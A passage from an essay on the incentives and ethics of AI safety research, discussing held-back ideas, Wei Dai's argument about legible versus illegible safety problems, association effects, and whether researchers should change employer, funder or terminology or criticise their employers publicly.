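Another difficulty is that avoiding harm rarely earns credit, as Jan Kulveit's research group, ACS, found when it held back its ideas. Kulveit thinks Ngo underestimates this. Ngo praised Daniel Kokotajlo for his integrity in leaving OpenAI, and Kulveit replied that if Kokotajlo had had even more foresight, he would never have joined, and nobody would have heard of him. Some of Ngo's own readers read him because he once worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

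Another researcher answered Kulveit that a capabilities job would pay perhaps ten times as much, but that not dying mattered more than a few million dollars. Kulveit thought few people could keep to this view for long, because their beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful. He thought people seldom decide to do harm for money, and that intelligent people just find cleverer justifications. He would rather change the incentives than rely on self-sacrifice. Ngo replied that he was mainly trying to influence a few leaders, whose example would be easier for others to follow.

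Funders could change the incentives a little by paying researchers who hold back ideas, but anyone could claim to have done so. As evidence, a researcher could leave a dated, encrypted description of the idea with a trusted organisation, then open it once someone else had published the same idea. According to Ngo, an independent researcher known as Janus knew about getting language models to reason step by step more than a year before it became common, and did little to publicise it. A dated record would let a funder reward a researcher in that position.

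### A harm that doesn't depend on the label

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, has argued that some safety research does harm by speeding up the release of AI systems. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and governments can understand it. They are unlikely to allow a system's release while they can see that such a problem is unsolved. If researchers solve it, the release comes sooner, which leaves less time to deal with *illegible* problems, those that leaders don't notice or don't understand. This harm is separate from association effects and capability spillover.

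For example, suppose leaders will release a very powerful system as soon as it stops telling obvious lies, and a less obvious problem will take six years to solve. If researchers stop the lies in three years instead of the expected five, the world loses two years of work on the less obvious problem before the release. A statistics department that had never heard of AI safety would cause the same loss by making the same discovery. The loss belongs in *D* in the formula because it comes from the findings.

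Wei Dai concludes that the best work makes hidden problems visible, which is nearly as good as solving them. An organisation that succeeds should consider moving on, because solving the now-visible problem could speed up the release of AI systems. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), Wei Dai's list of examples, includes the human tendency to overlook risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

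The argument assumes that leaders will hold back a system with obvious faults. One reader doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will release a faulty system anyway, fixing its obvious faults makes it safer without bringing the release forward. The same reader suspected that many hidden problems are neglected for good reasons, in which case Wei Dai's advice would move scarce researchers away from urgent work. Another reader objected that the fear of advancing capabilities has stopped people from thinking about alignment in new and concrete ways, and has probably prevented more good ideas than bad ones.

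Wei Dai's argument is strongest where something does make leaders delay a release, such as a law requiring companies to pass certain tests. Researchers who help companies pass those tests bring the release forward, and there may be nobody looking for dangers the tests don't cover.

### Keeping the research without the association

A researcher who thinks a project is valuable but its association is harmful can try to separate the two, most obviously by working somewhere else. Suppose the famous team's paper, which had a direct value of 10, a spillover of 4 and a 1/1,000 share of the association effects, came from a university instead. The university would have weaker models to study, so the paper's direct value might fall to 6 and its spillover to 3. But if its share fell to 1/6,000, the association effects would subtract only 2 points, and the paper would be worth 1 point instead of −6.

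Geoffrey Irving, who helped DeepMind build chatbots, moved to Britain's AI Security Institute. He still thinks the arguments for safety work inside companies are often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Researchers who leave a company lose access to its models and also the chance to explain problems to its staff from the inside. A reader suggested to Wei Dai that one way to make a hidden problem visible is to work at Anthropic and explain it to the staff. Wei Dai had been unhappy to hear that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the company, but agreed that this was a good point.

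Researchers can also change who funds them. A group funded by a government or a general science foundation is harder to present as part of a network run by a few donors, and can more easily criticise companies in which those donors have invested. But such funders may be slow, or unwilling to support unusual ideas. Government money also creates its own association, as Collin Burns's brief time at CAISI suggests. A mixture of funders gives a group more freedom than any single one, but requires more applications and reports. Disclosing the funders takes much less work. It doesn't remove the association, but it prevents the additional damage when someone discovers it later.

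Changing the name is easier than changing employer. Ngo would give up "alignment research" as a rallying cry, and thinks "AI safety" now mainly describes a social group. By contrast, Andrew Critch, a researcher who commented on Scholl's post, recommends saying "existential safety" more often. Critch's term makes the work harder for companies to imitate but ties it more closely to talk of extinction, which puts off many scientists. A plain description such as "detecting errors in language models" avoids both problems, but a paper that uses one may not reach the students and funders who look for the word "safety". If researchers with strong standards stop using the word, they leave it to people with weaker ones. A plain title can also look like concealment if the paper doesn't say who paid for the work and why.

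The last option is to keep the job and criticise the employer in public. Ngo thinks this is better evidence of integrity than giving to charity. People who never criticise their employers can mislead outsiders without saying anything false, because outsiders may take their silence for approval. Ngo thinks this happened with Paul Christiano at OpenAI. A researcher could prevent this by saying, when they join, which company policies they oppose and that working there doesn't mean they endorse those policies.

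Researchers who publicly criticize their company can lose their jobs, their access to models and their influence over colleagues who might have listened in private. Opponents of all AI regulation can also quote the criticism against the whole field. So it makes sense to raise minor disagreements privately first. The case for speaking publicly is much stronger when the company is using a researcher's name or presence to reassure people about something the researcher thinks is dangerous, because staying silent then contributes to the harm.
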